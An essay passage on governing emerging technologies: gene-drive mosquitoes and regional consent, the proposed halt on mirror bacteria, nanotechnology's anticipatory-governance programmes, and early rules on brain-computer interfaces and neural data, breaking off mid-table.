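In *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction*, Hammond, Galizi and colleagues (2015) built drives that disrupted three genes the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* needs for female fertility. One of them spread through a caged population as predicted for four generations, but was becoming less common by the eighth, according to the proceedings of the *Second WIN International Conference* on insecticide resistance. The mosquitoes had become resistant to it. Cells sometimes repair the drive's cut without copying the drive,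 which can leave a changed sequence that the drive can no longer cut. If the changed gene still works, its carriers have more offspring than the drive's carriers and gradually replace them.

The same group then chose a target that tolerates very little change. The gene *doublesex* helps determine an insect's sex, and the targeted part is almost identical across mosquito species, presumably because most changes to it are severely harmful. Females with two copies of the drive are sterile, while males and females with one copy can breed and pass it on. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of the drive in two cages of 600 mosquitoes, a quarter of them males with one copy. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito carried the drive. Egg production fell as it spread, and both populations died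 out. A follow-up paper, *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, reports that within a year the drive eliminated populations with a more natural mix of ages, again without resistance.

Cage experiments are a weak test for resistance because they use so few insects. If one cut in a million produced a working resistant gene, a cage of a few thousand mosquitoes would probably never produce one, but a hundred million wild mosquitoes would produce about a hundred in a single generation. A drive that worked for several years and then failed could leave people worse off for a time, since they would have lost some of the immunity that comes from repeated infection.

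In *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive*, North, Burt and Godfray (2020) simulated releases of gene-drive mosquitoes over a million square kilometres of West Africa. If no resistance appeared and the drive had no extra side effects, the mosquito population settled at about 95 per cent below its original level after four years. The species survived because the model's landscape, like real ones, was patchy, and mosquitoes could recolonise places where the drive had died out along with its hosts.

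Other designs are meant to fade out. *A male-drive female-sterile system* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes a drive that sterilises any female with even one copy, so only males can pass it on. In a stable population, a male leaves on average one son who survives to breed. If 97.5 per cent of sons inherit the drive, each carrier leaves on average 0.975 carrier sons, and the drive slowly disappears unless people release more. Repeated releases eliminated caged populations. The system in *A confinable female-lethal population suppression system in the malaria vector, Anopheles gambiae* (Smidler, Pai and colleagues, 2023) has two components and kills females instead of sterilising them.

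A government that regretted using one of these designs could stop the releases and wait. But for as long as it used the design, it would have to keep paying for releases over huge and often remote areas. A self-sustaining drive is cheap because the mosquitoes spread it themselves, which is also why nobody can recall it. Some biologists have suggested releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but that would leave engineered DNA in the population and would depend on the second drive working better than the first.

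### Who may consent

There were an estimated 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with about 95 per cent of the burden in Africa, writes the mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. About three-quarters of those it kills there are children under five. Mosquitoes are surviving insecticides, parasites are becoming less sensitive to drugs, and malaria programmes had $3.9 billion in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion. Okumu wants African countries to test gene drives themselves. If a drive prevented only a tenth of the deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 deaths that it could have prevented. That has to be weighed against the value of learning more before doing something irreversible.

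Rosen, in *Mosquitoes are a choice*, argues that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and people only need the courage to use it. That seems premature for gene drives, because cage experiments can't fully show how resistance would develop in the wild. But opponents who call inaction the cautious choice are ignoring the deaths these diseases cause.

Being brave enough to use a gene drive also doesn't settle who should decide on its release. No villager can opt out of a change to the local mosquitoes, so researchers ask for the community's agreement instead of each resident's. A self-sustaining drive would then spread to communities that nobody had asked, and mosquitoes could carry one released in Burkina Faso into any of its six neighbours. If one government's approval were enough, the keenest government would decide for the whole region, as in the unilateralist's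 curse. Giving every government a veto would let the most reluctant one decide instead, including for children in countries that wanted to go ahead.

A regional vote might be a reasonable compromise, like the two-thirds vote that can tighten the Montreal Protocol. In West Africa, the obvious body to hold one is the regional bloc ECOWAS, but Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left it in January 2025.

Burkina Faso had been the leading site for Target Malaria, an international research project funded largely by the Gates Foundation. The project released sterile modified male mosquitoes in the village of Bana in 2019 and a second modified strain elsewhere in the country in August 2025. The national biosafety agency had authorised both releases. Neither strain carried a gene drive, but the releases were steps towards one, meant to give researchers, regulators and villagers some practice. Local campaigners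 objected to the risks and to foreign control of the work. On 22 August 2025 the military government ordered the project to stop all activities in the country and destroy its modified mosquitoes.

The order could work because the insects could not spread by themselves. If a self-sustaining drive had already been released, the order would have closed a laboratory but left the drive in the wild. The government can still do nothing about a release in a neighboring country.

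Tanzanian scientists have built a gene-drive mosquito, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). The Transmission Zero project at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute aims to make mosquitoes unable to carry the malaria parasite, its principal scientist, Dickson Lwetoijera, told a conference in Arusha (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026). Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

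### Close votes and voluntary guidance

The main international rules come from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country has joined, though the United States has not. In a 2018 decision, published on the treaty portal InforMEA, the convention's members recognised that "research and analysis are needed" before anyone considers releasing gene-drive organisms, and favoured assessing risks case by case. In 2024 the members of the convention's biosafety protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on making these assessments.

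Conservationists have fought over a stricter rule. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, considered two motions in Abu Dhabi. The first set out a policy on synthetic biology that calls for case-by-case decisions and for the free, prior and informed consent of affected communities. IUCN (2025) says the policy neither supports nor opposes the technology. The motion passed on 14 October with 88 per cent of the vote, according to Revive & Restore (2025), a group that promotes biotechnology in conservation.

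The second motion called for a moratorium. One version, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), would have asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that can replicate and spread in nature, explicitly including gene drives. Minderoo, an Australian member, argued that a moratorium would contradict the 2018 decision. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) recounts that members cut off that debate and narrowly rejected the motion on 15 October. GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetic modification, puts the margin at one vote. Neither result could have bound a government, and a body this divided is unlikely to give a government much help in defending a decision either way.

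Governments were divided too. Negotiators left so many passages of the draft decision on synthetic biology in dispute that most of the argument was left to the Convention's conference in October 2026, according to the Third World Network, a critic of the technology. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* reports that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment but disagreed about precaution and scanning for future technologies. The conference ended in Yerevan on 31 October with decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Case-by-case assessment is a sensible way to judge a particular mosquito, but two neighbouring countries can assess the same mosquito and reach different conclusions.

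### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Known life consistently uses one form of each of its main building blocks. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which all of these molecules were reversed.

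Such a cell should work much as an ordinary one does, but immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria might not recognise it, because both identify microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants while escaping many of their defences, and multiply in soil or seawater with few natural enemies. Unlike a gene drive, which stays within animals that can breed with each other, it would not depend on any one species.

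In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* alongside a long technical report on whether such bacteria are feasible and what harm they might do. Two of the signatories, writing in Think Global Health, say that the group included two Nobel laureates, that the organisms could be 10 to 30 years away, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. One of them, Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell but gave up that goal.

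The group asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It said that research aimed at creating them should not be allowed, and that funders should announce that they will not pay for it. The signatories did not think built-in safeguards were enough, because these might fail or be removed. Biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had relied on weakened bacteria for much of their safety, but ordinary immune systems could have attacked the organisms they feared.

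The group planned follow-up meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, and the Paris meeting took place in June 2025. Philanthropists have paid for some of these discussions through a dedicated fund. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025. In November 2026 the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) for officials who might come across the subject. The guide gives the same range of 10 to 30 years. These steps are advisory, and in most places a laboratory that ignored them would not break any law written specifically for mirror life.

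### What a ban would cost

Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, so the argument about its dangers is based on chemistry and on experiments with single molecules. A mirror bacterium might starve, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, or grow too slowly to matter. Immune systems might cope better than the signatories expect. These doubts are reasonable, but the obvious way to resolve them is to build the organism, which is the step being debated. Molina and Rowland also relied on laboratory chemistry when they warned about CFCs, and they were right about what would damage the ozone layer but wrong about where. An error that large, overstating or understating the danger, is quite possible for mirror bacteria too.

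A ban on mirror cells could also hinder useful research. Enzymes break down mirror-image drugs slowly, so the drugs might last longer in the body, and mirror molecules may help explain how life began. Much of this research could continue under a ban because chemists can make mirror molecules without a mirror cell, but a living mirror cell could probably make large ones far more cheaply.

Deciding which research to prohibit is harder than agreeing that mirror life is a bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says nearly everyone shares that view. But the article reports that preventing mirror life is proving more difficult than this agreement suggests. A rule against complete mirror cells would leave almost all current work alone, but it would let laboratories come within a step or two of making one. A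 rule against the machinery for making mirror proteins would stop laboratories much earlier, but would take away a tool that drug researchers want. Some scientists are pressing for an outright ban and others for heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026).

An early line seems the better choice if the warning is even roughly right. Drawing it too early would make research chemicals more expensive for some years, but regulators could move it later, whereas they could not correct a line drawn too late. Detection would not change this much. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which would help enforce a ban but would not remove organisms already in the soil.

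### Halting something that does not exist

The campaign against mirror life began with advantages that most such campaigns have lacked. No company sells a mirror organism, no patient is waiting for one, and few laboratories have the skills to work towards one. Several of the people best able to build one joined the call to stop, and they could still get most of the benefits they had hoped for from mirror-image molecules. Gene drives have no comparable substitute. Nets, drugs and vaccines save many lives but have not ended malaria, so a ban on gene drives would have identifiable victims.

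States also have less reason to compete over mirror bacteria. In the game used earlier for nuclear weapons, building alone was worth 4 to a state and stopping together was worth 3, so each had a reason to cheat. A mirror bacterium would threaten its maker's own people and crops, so building it alone is worth far less than 3. Each state's best choice is then to stop as long as the others do, even without inspectors. This depends on every state believing the warning, and it does not cover a group that wants to cause a catastrophe or a researcher who sincerely thinks the danger is exaggerated. The number of people who could make that mistake will probably grow as the tools get cheaper.

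The halt has also been easy to keep so far because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so the lack of one is not evidence of restraint. The biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974, by contrast, gave up experiments they could have started within weeks. Funders can write a refusal to support work on mirror bacteria into their grant terms now, while hardly anyone has a project to lose. In ten years they may have to refuse a laboratory that has already built most of the parts for good medical reasons.

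## Nanotechnology: foresight and philosophers in the research programme

Around the year 2000, some writers feared that nanotechnology would produce microscopic machines able to copy themselves without limit, much as mirror bacteria might. Nobody has built such a machine. While the fear was still recent, the United States began paying social scientists and philosophers to study nanotechnology and to work alongside the people developing it. Their work is the main test so far of anticipatory governance as a funded practice.

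### The machines that nobody built

The American engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines he called assemblers, which he expected to build objects by fitting molecules together one at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. Ball explains in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that these machines would be mostly diamond, which is pure carbon, so they would need carbon to copy themselves and could take it from sugar, wood or people.

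In Drexler's example, each machine copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine has become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. People called the result "grey goo". Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the idea famous in an April 2000 article in *Wired*, where he urged scientists to give up research that might lead to self-replicating machines.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped molecule of carbon, argued in 2001 that chemistry did not allow such machines. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, an assembler would have to hold several atoms at once in a space about a billionth of a metre across. Its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already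 build proteins piece by piece. Smalley answered that cells do this in water, where materials such as steel and crystalline silicon cannot be made. Drexler said that his machines would work without water, by mechanically bringing reactive molecules together.

Drexler and Smalley published their last exchange in December 2003, and neither persuaded the other. Smalley had good objections to one conception of an assembler but did not prove that assemblers were impossible, and Drexler had no working device. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might eventually do.

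The fear of grey goo faded anyway. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves, so somebody would have to design grey goo on purpose. In July that year the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering told the British government that self-replicating machines were too remote a prospect to need regulation. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already putting into products such as sunscreen. A substance can behave differently as nanoparticles than in bulk, and may be more toxic. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and that industry avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more.

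Nanotechnology is therefore a case where a feared runaway did not happen, but governance had little to do with that. Nobody knew how to build an assembler, and few funders paid anyone to try.

### A law that asked for social research

In November 2003 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which gave the federal nanotechnology programme a legal basis. The act called for regular public discussions, through means such as citizens' panels, and for "integrating research on societal, ethical, and environmental concerns" with the technical research, though only "insofar as possible" (Guston 2012, *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*).

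Congress had an earlier model to improve on. In 1988 James Watson, who was about to lead the American part of the Human Genome Project, promised that some of its money would go to ethics. The project set aside about 3 per cent of its budget at first, and later 5 per cent, for research on ethical, legal and social questions. The sum was unusually large for ethicists, who used it to study matters such as privacy and genetic discrimination. Their work informed the debate that led to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers. But they had almost no say in how the project read the genome or what it did next. Critics complained that the ethics programme lacked independence, power and a clear mandate.

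The nanotechnology law was intended to bring such scholars closer to the research but did not guarantee them a share of the money. The government funded two centres for nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, with roughly $25 million between them over ten years. Guston puts all the social and ethical research at less than 1 per cent of federal spending on nanotechnology. This was a smaller share of the budget than under the arrangement the new one was meant to improve on.

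Guston directed the Arizona centre, known as CNS-ASU, from October 2005 to September 2016. According to the centre, its staff tracked the field through patents and publications, surveyed public opinion, wrote scenarios for people to discuss, and worked with scientists in their laboratories. The award text from the National Science Foundation set an ambitious goal, to "guide trajectories" of nanotechnology towards socially desirable outcomes and away from undesirable ones. The centre can fairly be judged by that goal, which goes beyond helping people to think.

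### Brochures from the future

Much of the centre's foresight work consisted of short fictional scenes. The writers extrapolated them from current research, then asked scientists working at the nanoscale whether they were technically plausible. *National Citizens’ Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reprints several, which read like sales brochures.

One scene advertises a system for finding people through the sewers. Machines at the treatment plant sequence DNA from waste water and compare it with a national register of genomes in less than a second. With portable sequencers further up the pipes, the police can follow one person around a city. Another scene sells a brain chip that feeds in information overnight, so that its owner wakes up knowing it. According to the cheerful brochure, the brain comes to depend on the chip, and the owner then cannot sleep without a magnetic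 cage locked to the head and neck. The writers left readers to decide how they felt about this.

Checking the scenes with scientists kept them from contradicting known physics, but it tested only part of their plausibility. A nanoscientist can judge whether sequencing might become fast and cheap enough to use in a sewer. The scene also requires a nearly complete register of the population's DNA, which depends on legislators, and a nanoscientist has no special insight into what they will do. Health agencies have since begun routinely testing sewage to track viruses through whole populations. The United States still has no register of everyone's genome, so nobody could use the system to look up any given person.

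### The citizens' forum

In March 2008 the centre used these scenes in the National Citizens' Technology Forum, on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Seventy-four people took part at six sites, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. The organisers recruited them through newspaper and internet advertisements and paid them $500 each.

The participants read a 61-page briefing, which two outside reviewers had checked for accuracy and balance. Each group met at its own site for a weekend and then joined the others online for nine two-hour sessions, some of which included experts they could question. After a second weekend together, each group wrote a report that all its members could accept. The organisers did not try to merge the six reports.

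All six groups doubted that existing regulation was adequate for enhancement technologies and wanted more public information and discussion. Some proposed a new agency, while others preferred to strengthen the Food and Drug Administration. Five groups wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement, and five wanted fair access to whatever emerged.

Questionnaires before and after the month recorded how opinions changed:

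| View of risks and benefits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits will exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| Risks and benefits are equal | 16% | 23% |
| Risks will exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |

Among people who had an opinion, the share expecting more benefit than risk fell only slightly, from about 51 to 47 per cent. The share expecting more risk than benefit rose from about 13 to 29 per cent. Participants also became less supportive of public spending on enhancement research, although 98 per cent called themselves hopeful both before and after.

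In answer to a separate question before the forum, 82 per cent said they were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks. By the end, the figure had fallen to 66 per cent. If everyone answered both questions beforehand, at least 37 per cent must have expressed this certainty while also saying that they had no opinion. Early enthusiasm for an unfamiliar technology is evidently a poor guide to what people think, which is a good reason to give them a month to consider it.

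The forum was a weaker guide to what Americans in general would conclude. About 31 per cent of the participants had been to graduate school, compared with 9 per cent of the country, and only 9 per cent were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent nationally. The questionnaires also cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of reading the 61-page briefing, which might have changed people's minds just as much on its own.

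The method came from Denmark, where the Board of Technology, a public body, ran similar conferences and passed the results to parliament. According to Participedia, the American organisers presented their findings to a group of policymakers and researchers, but *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that the forum had no formal or direct connection to policymakers' decisions. The participants seem to have recognised this, since Hamlett and colleagues found that they left feeling more competent to discuss such questions but less confident that they could affect political outcomes.

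### A humanist in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy at the Arizona centre, worked on decisions that researchers could change themselves. After studying one set of researchers for 33 months, he designed a quicker version of the method and led the Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) project. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, describe how ten doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities joined twenty laboratories, two each, in about ten countries. Some of the laboratories worked on genetics or synthetic biology rather than nanotechnology.

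Each student regularly asked researchers a set of questions about a decision they were facing, but did not tell them what to choose. The questions covered the *opportunity* (the situation that calls for a choice), the *considerations* that bear on it, the *alternatives*, and the likely *outcomes*. A chemist choosing a solvent, for example, may at first mention only price and purity, and only the two solvents her group always uses. After several weeks of the same questions, she may also think about the fumes, the people who handle the waste, and a third solvent that nobody had considered.

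Fisher calls this midstream modulation. Upstream, governments and funders decide which research to pay for, and downstream, regulators deal with the products. In between, researchers make many small technical choices, and Fisher's method is meant to widen what they take into account.

Many of the researchers at first denied making any choices. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, after finishing the exercise, a researcher in the same study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!"

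Some of them also changed what they did. After the philosopher Daan Schuurbiers raised questions about safety in a talk to one group, several members started wearing their lab coats again. Paul Ellwood, a management student, worked with a researcher who was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stuck to the plates. Tests on the wet part of the cycle had shown nothing. The idea of studying the dry part came up during Ellwood's questions, and when the researcher switched to it, the new tests were much more revealing.

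In the most interesting case, Bastien Miorin, a student associated with the project, asked an environmental engineering laboratory how it disposed of nanomaterials. One researcher dismissed the discussion as "a waste of time", but soon afterwards he stopped putting the materials in the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous. The group could not settle the question that Miorin's conversation had raised. Only a regulator could properly do so, and Fisher's project had no authority over regulators.

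A year and a half after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director said that some of the changes had "stuck" and others had not. He thought the ones that lasted were those that fitted a student's own reasons for doing the research.

These are believable reports of modest changes, but the students who asked the questions also recorded the results, in laboratories that had agreed to host them. Fisher's project studied laboratories in pairs, but both laboratories in each pair received a visitor, so comparing them could show how one place differed from another but not what would have happened without the visits. Researchers change their methods all the time, and someone would probably have tried the dry cycle eventually.

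### If and then

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought much of the ethical work on nanotechnology focused on the wrong questions. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a common but misleading form of argument. A writer starts with an "if", such as the possibility that molecular manufacturing will work within a few decades, and continues with a "then", that society must prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise its economies. The writer has turned a remote possibility into a present duty without examining the "if".

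The trick can be used to demand support as well as caution. It is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Some enthusiasts drop the condition and claim that anyone who questions research on ageing today is an accomplice to murder. *Against nanoethics*, from *Soft Machines*, adds that early ethical debate can make an untested future look more credible.

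Nordmann's main complaint is that ethical concern is scarce and is being wasted. He thinks people who devote it to immortality have less left for technologies already in use. He accepts some conditional forecasts. If people are warned that the Netherlands will flood if present warming continues, they can check whether the warming is continuing and whether they can stop it. Assemblers had no comparable trend to check. Nordmann and the Dutch scholar Arie Rip later called for a "reality check" on a technology's promises before any ethical discussion of them, as *From Nano to Quantum* recounts.

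A low probability does not by itself justify ignoring something. A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, which deserves considerable attention. If the chance is one in a billion, the average falls to a thousandth of a death. The argument for preparing therefore depends heavily on the probability, which "if and then" reasoning leaves out. Nordmann is right to insist on examining the "if", although his preference for likely developments could lead people to neglect unlikely disasters.

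Nordmann later criticised anticipatory governance itself. *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* argues that people can prepare without any knowledge of the future. Firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station because they know that aeroplanes crash in the world as it is. Preparing for a society transformed by new technology is different because its members will have changed too, and he considers it paternalistic to judge their devices by present values. He also thinks that looking ahead makes people overlook the present. Policymakers expected the latest science to determine the future energy mix, and fracking, an old idea, surprised them.

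Guston answers that anticipation is not prediction, and that plausible scenes are a way to practise responding. He also warns that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help perpetuate its injustices.

Guston's best example comes from the history of the atomic bomb. By 1903 the British chemist Frederick Soddy understood that atoms held enormous energy, though he didn't know how it might be released. He wrote about the possibility for the public, and H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's work for a 1914 novel about atomic war. Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. When he thought of the chain reaction the following year, he wanted to keep it secret because, he said, Wells had shown him what it would mean. The chemist Michael Polanyi later claimed that nobody could have foreseen such uses, since he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had failed to think of any in a radio discussion in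 January 1945. Guston replies that their failure to imagine such uses does not show that nobody could have.

The example shows that a speculative story can prepare someone to recognise a danger when it arrives. But Guston chose Soddy knowing how things turned out. Like Soddy, Drexler reasoned from accepted physics to a device he could not build, and forty years later there is still no assembler. Szilard also could not control the danger he recognised, since his attempt at secrecy failed and he went on to promote the bomb.

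The two philosophies are closer than they sound. Nordmann welcomes imagined worlds as proposals that people can judge by their own values, provided nobody presents them as futures already taking shape. The sewer scene could be presented either way. His complaint about diverted attention applies fairly well to the citizens' forum, which spent a month on enhancements that mostly did not exist while companies were already selling products with nanoparticles in them. It hardly applies to Fisher's project, which usually dealt with something a researcher was doing that week.

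### Whether the field changed course

In its third annual report, CNS-ASU listed among its achievements a demonstration that contact with social scientists can lead nanotechnology researchers to make more reflective decisions. There is little sign that these decisions changed the direction of nanotechnology as a whole.

The clearest restrictions on nanomaterials came through ordinary product law. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics makers to label nano-sized ingredients. In 2022 it banned the white pigment titanium dioxide, which contains many nano-sized particles, as a food additive. Its food safety agency had reviewed the toxicological evidence and could no longer rule out damage to DNA.

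*An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct review of the Arizona centre. It assesses the merits of social science that produces knowledge and also makes scientists more reflective and more responsive to society. Fisher and Guston are two of its five authors, so the review is partly a self-assessment. It focuses on the capacity of researchers and research communities to respond, and building that capacity is a more modest aim than guiding the trajectory of a field. A community can become more responsive and still develop the same products if its funders and customers want the same things as before.

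Outsiders to the centre were cautious too. Ana Viseu, who spent three years as the in-house social scientist at Cornell University's nanotechnology facility and a national network of such facilities, observes in *Caring for Nanotechnology* (2015) that hiring social scientists had become increasingly mainstream while the results remained understudied. The NNI, the federal nanotechnology programme, has since acknowledged that it could do more on the social side of responsible development, beyond health and environmental safety. The methods have spread to other fields, however. *Researching the future* describes scenario planning for human genome editing that draws on the same approach.

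Funders could run a better test by sending visitors to a random half of the laboratories willing to host one, and having someone other than the visitors record what all the laboratories did about matters such as waste and the choice of materials. Twenty laboratories would probably be too few. Suppose six of ten visited laboratories changed how they disposed of nanomaterials, and two of ten unvisited ones did. Even if the visits had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in six.

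What the visitors asked laboratories to give up would also matter. Wearing a lab coat or running a different test takes very little effort, and the dishwasher study improved as a result. None of the changes that Fisher and Guston describe required anyone to abandon a promising line of research. He Jiankui also had thoughtful colleagues who questioned what he was doing, but he went ahead because he wanted the result and had the money to get it.

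## Neurotechnology: rules written while the devices are still rare

Neurotechnology is equipment that records or changes the activity of the nervous system. When governments agreed on the first international standard for it in 2019, only a few dozen people had ever controlled a computer through electrodes in the brain. The total is probably still in the low hundreds. Conditions for early governance have rarely been better, because companies need a regulator's approval to sell an implant, there are few companies to watch, and philosophers and lawyers joined the discussion near the beginning.

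### What the devices can do

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine. The most capable ones use implanted electrodes. Casey Harrell, an American climate campaigner who lost his voice to the nerve disease ALS, has electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. When he tries to talk, the electrodes pick up the signals that would normally go to his mouth and throat. Software estimates which sounds he is trying to make and assembles them into the most likely words, and a computer voice speaks them.

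Harrell produced more than 1.9 million words this way in nearly two years, at about 56 a minute, according to bdnews24's *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). That averages a little under 50 minutes of speech a day, at roughly a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he used the implant without researchers present. The 99% accuracy comes from controlled tests, and at his speed it means about one wrong word every two minutes. Two systems that other teams described in 2023 reached 62 and 78 words a minute but got about one word in four wrong.

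Another research group, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, built an interface that conveys speech and upper-body gestures together (NIH, *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language*, 2026). The Texan company Paradromics (2026) announced that its first speech participant had talked to her grandchildren by phone in her own words.

China has the most users of implanted brain-computer interfaces. About 120 people there have had an implant for more than a month and still have it, according to 科技区角's trade report *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). In March 2026 China's regulator approved the first implanted brain-computer interface to go on sale anywhere. The device controls an air-powered glove for people with spinal injuries, and doctors have written 12 commercial prescriptions for it.

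Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has had more than 30 participants. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it begin a pivotal trial in November 2026, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. A competitor, Synchron, had reported ten patients a year earlier. These counts add up to about 160 people, not including university trials. Implants that only send signals inwards are far more common, and more than a million people have received cochlear implants for hearing.

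Consumer headsets are much cruder. They use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical rhythms through the scalp. The skull blurs together the activity of millions of cells, so a headset can follow sleep stages and roughly indicate drowsiness or attention, but it can't produce sentences like Harrell's. A lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, told LaCasse that dozens of companies make consumer products that use brain data (*New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*). An official at Britain's data protection regulator said that the latest devices were not yet in wide use.

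### Which conditions are present

Neurotechnology is not currently a runaway technology, because nobody has tried to stop it and failed. Only some of the five conditions that could make it one have appeared.

Headsets have already spread, since they cost a few hundred dollars and hobbyists build their own from open designs. Implants are still rare because they need specialised factories, surgeons and years of trials, all of which a regulator can inspect. They do not self-propagate, since each new user needs an operation. The fear of self-acceleration is that people with enhanced minds might design better enhancements, but no implant has yet made a healthy scientist better at science.

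Rivalry is harder to judge, but it looks like ordinary industrial competition. The Chinese government wants technical breakthroughs by 2027 and globally influential companies by 2030. *Towards an EU neurotechnology strategy*, from the European think tank CFG, calls the field a strategic asset and says early movers can shape standards and capture talent and data. The nuclear powers built weapons they would have preferred nobody to have, whereas there is little sign that companies or governments would rather not develop implants.

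Entrenchment has begun on a small scale, starting with patients who have implants. More than 350 people received retinal implants from the American company Second Sight, which stopped supporting the devices around 2020 when it ran short of money. The patients could not switch to another supplier, and some lost their artificial sight when a part failed.

Data may also entrench the leading firms. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in October 2026 that Neuralink had trained an AI system on 50,000 hours of brain signals, and that calibrating the implant for a user now took a fraction of the time it once did. A competitor with ten patients, each using an implant for four hours a day, would need almost three and a half years to collect that much data.

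### The rules so far

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology was the first international standard in the field, according to the European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of Neurotechnologies*. The Recommendation's nine principles include assessing safety, protecting brain data, encouraging public debate and watching for misuse. Member governments are expected to follow it, but it is not legally binding.

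Chile went further in October 2021 by amending its constitution. Under the amendment, scientific and technological development must respect people's physical and mental integrity, and legislators must give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. The amendment is binding, though it leaves the detailed conditions to ordinary laws.

Guido Girardi, a physician who had championed the amendment as a senator, then tested it himself. He bought a headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv and chose the free licence. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief on Girardi's side, describes the terms in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Girardi could not see his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence. Emotiv would keep them in its cloud even if he deleted his account, and could share them for purposes he had never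 specifically approved.

In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's constitutional rights, the first such ruling anywhere against a consumer neurotechnology company. The court ordered the company to delete his data and told health and customs officials to examine the device. In Chile a judgment formally binds only the parties to the case, so other users would have to sue or wait for legislation.

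The United States has no general federal privacy law, but some states have passed their own laws on neural data. The *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) from EBRAINS, a European brain-research network, lists California, Colorado and Montana. A fourth state law, in Connecticut, took effect in July 2026. All four laws bind companies, but they differ in what they cover and require.

| State | Signals covered | Main duty |
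|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves, if the data serve to identify people | Get consent first |
| California (2025) | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves, but not inferences from other kinds of data | Limit certain uses if the customer asks |
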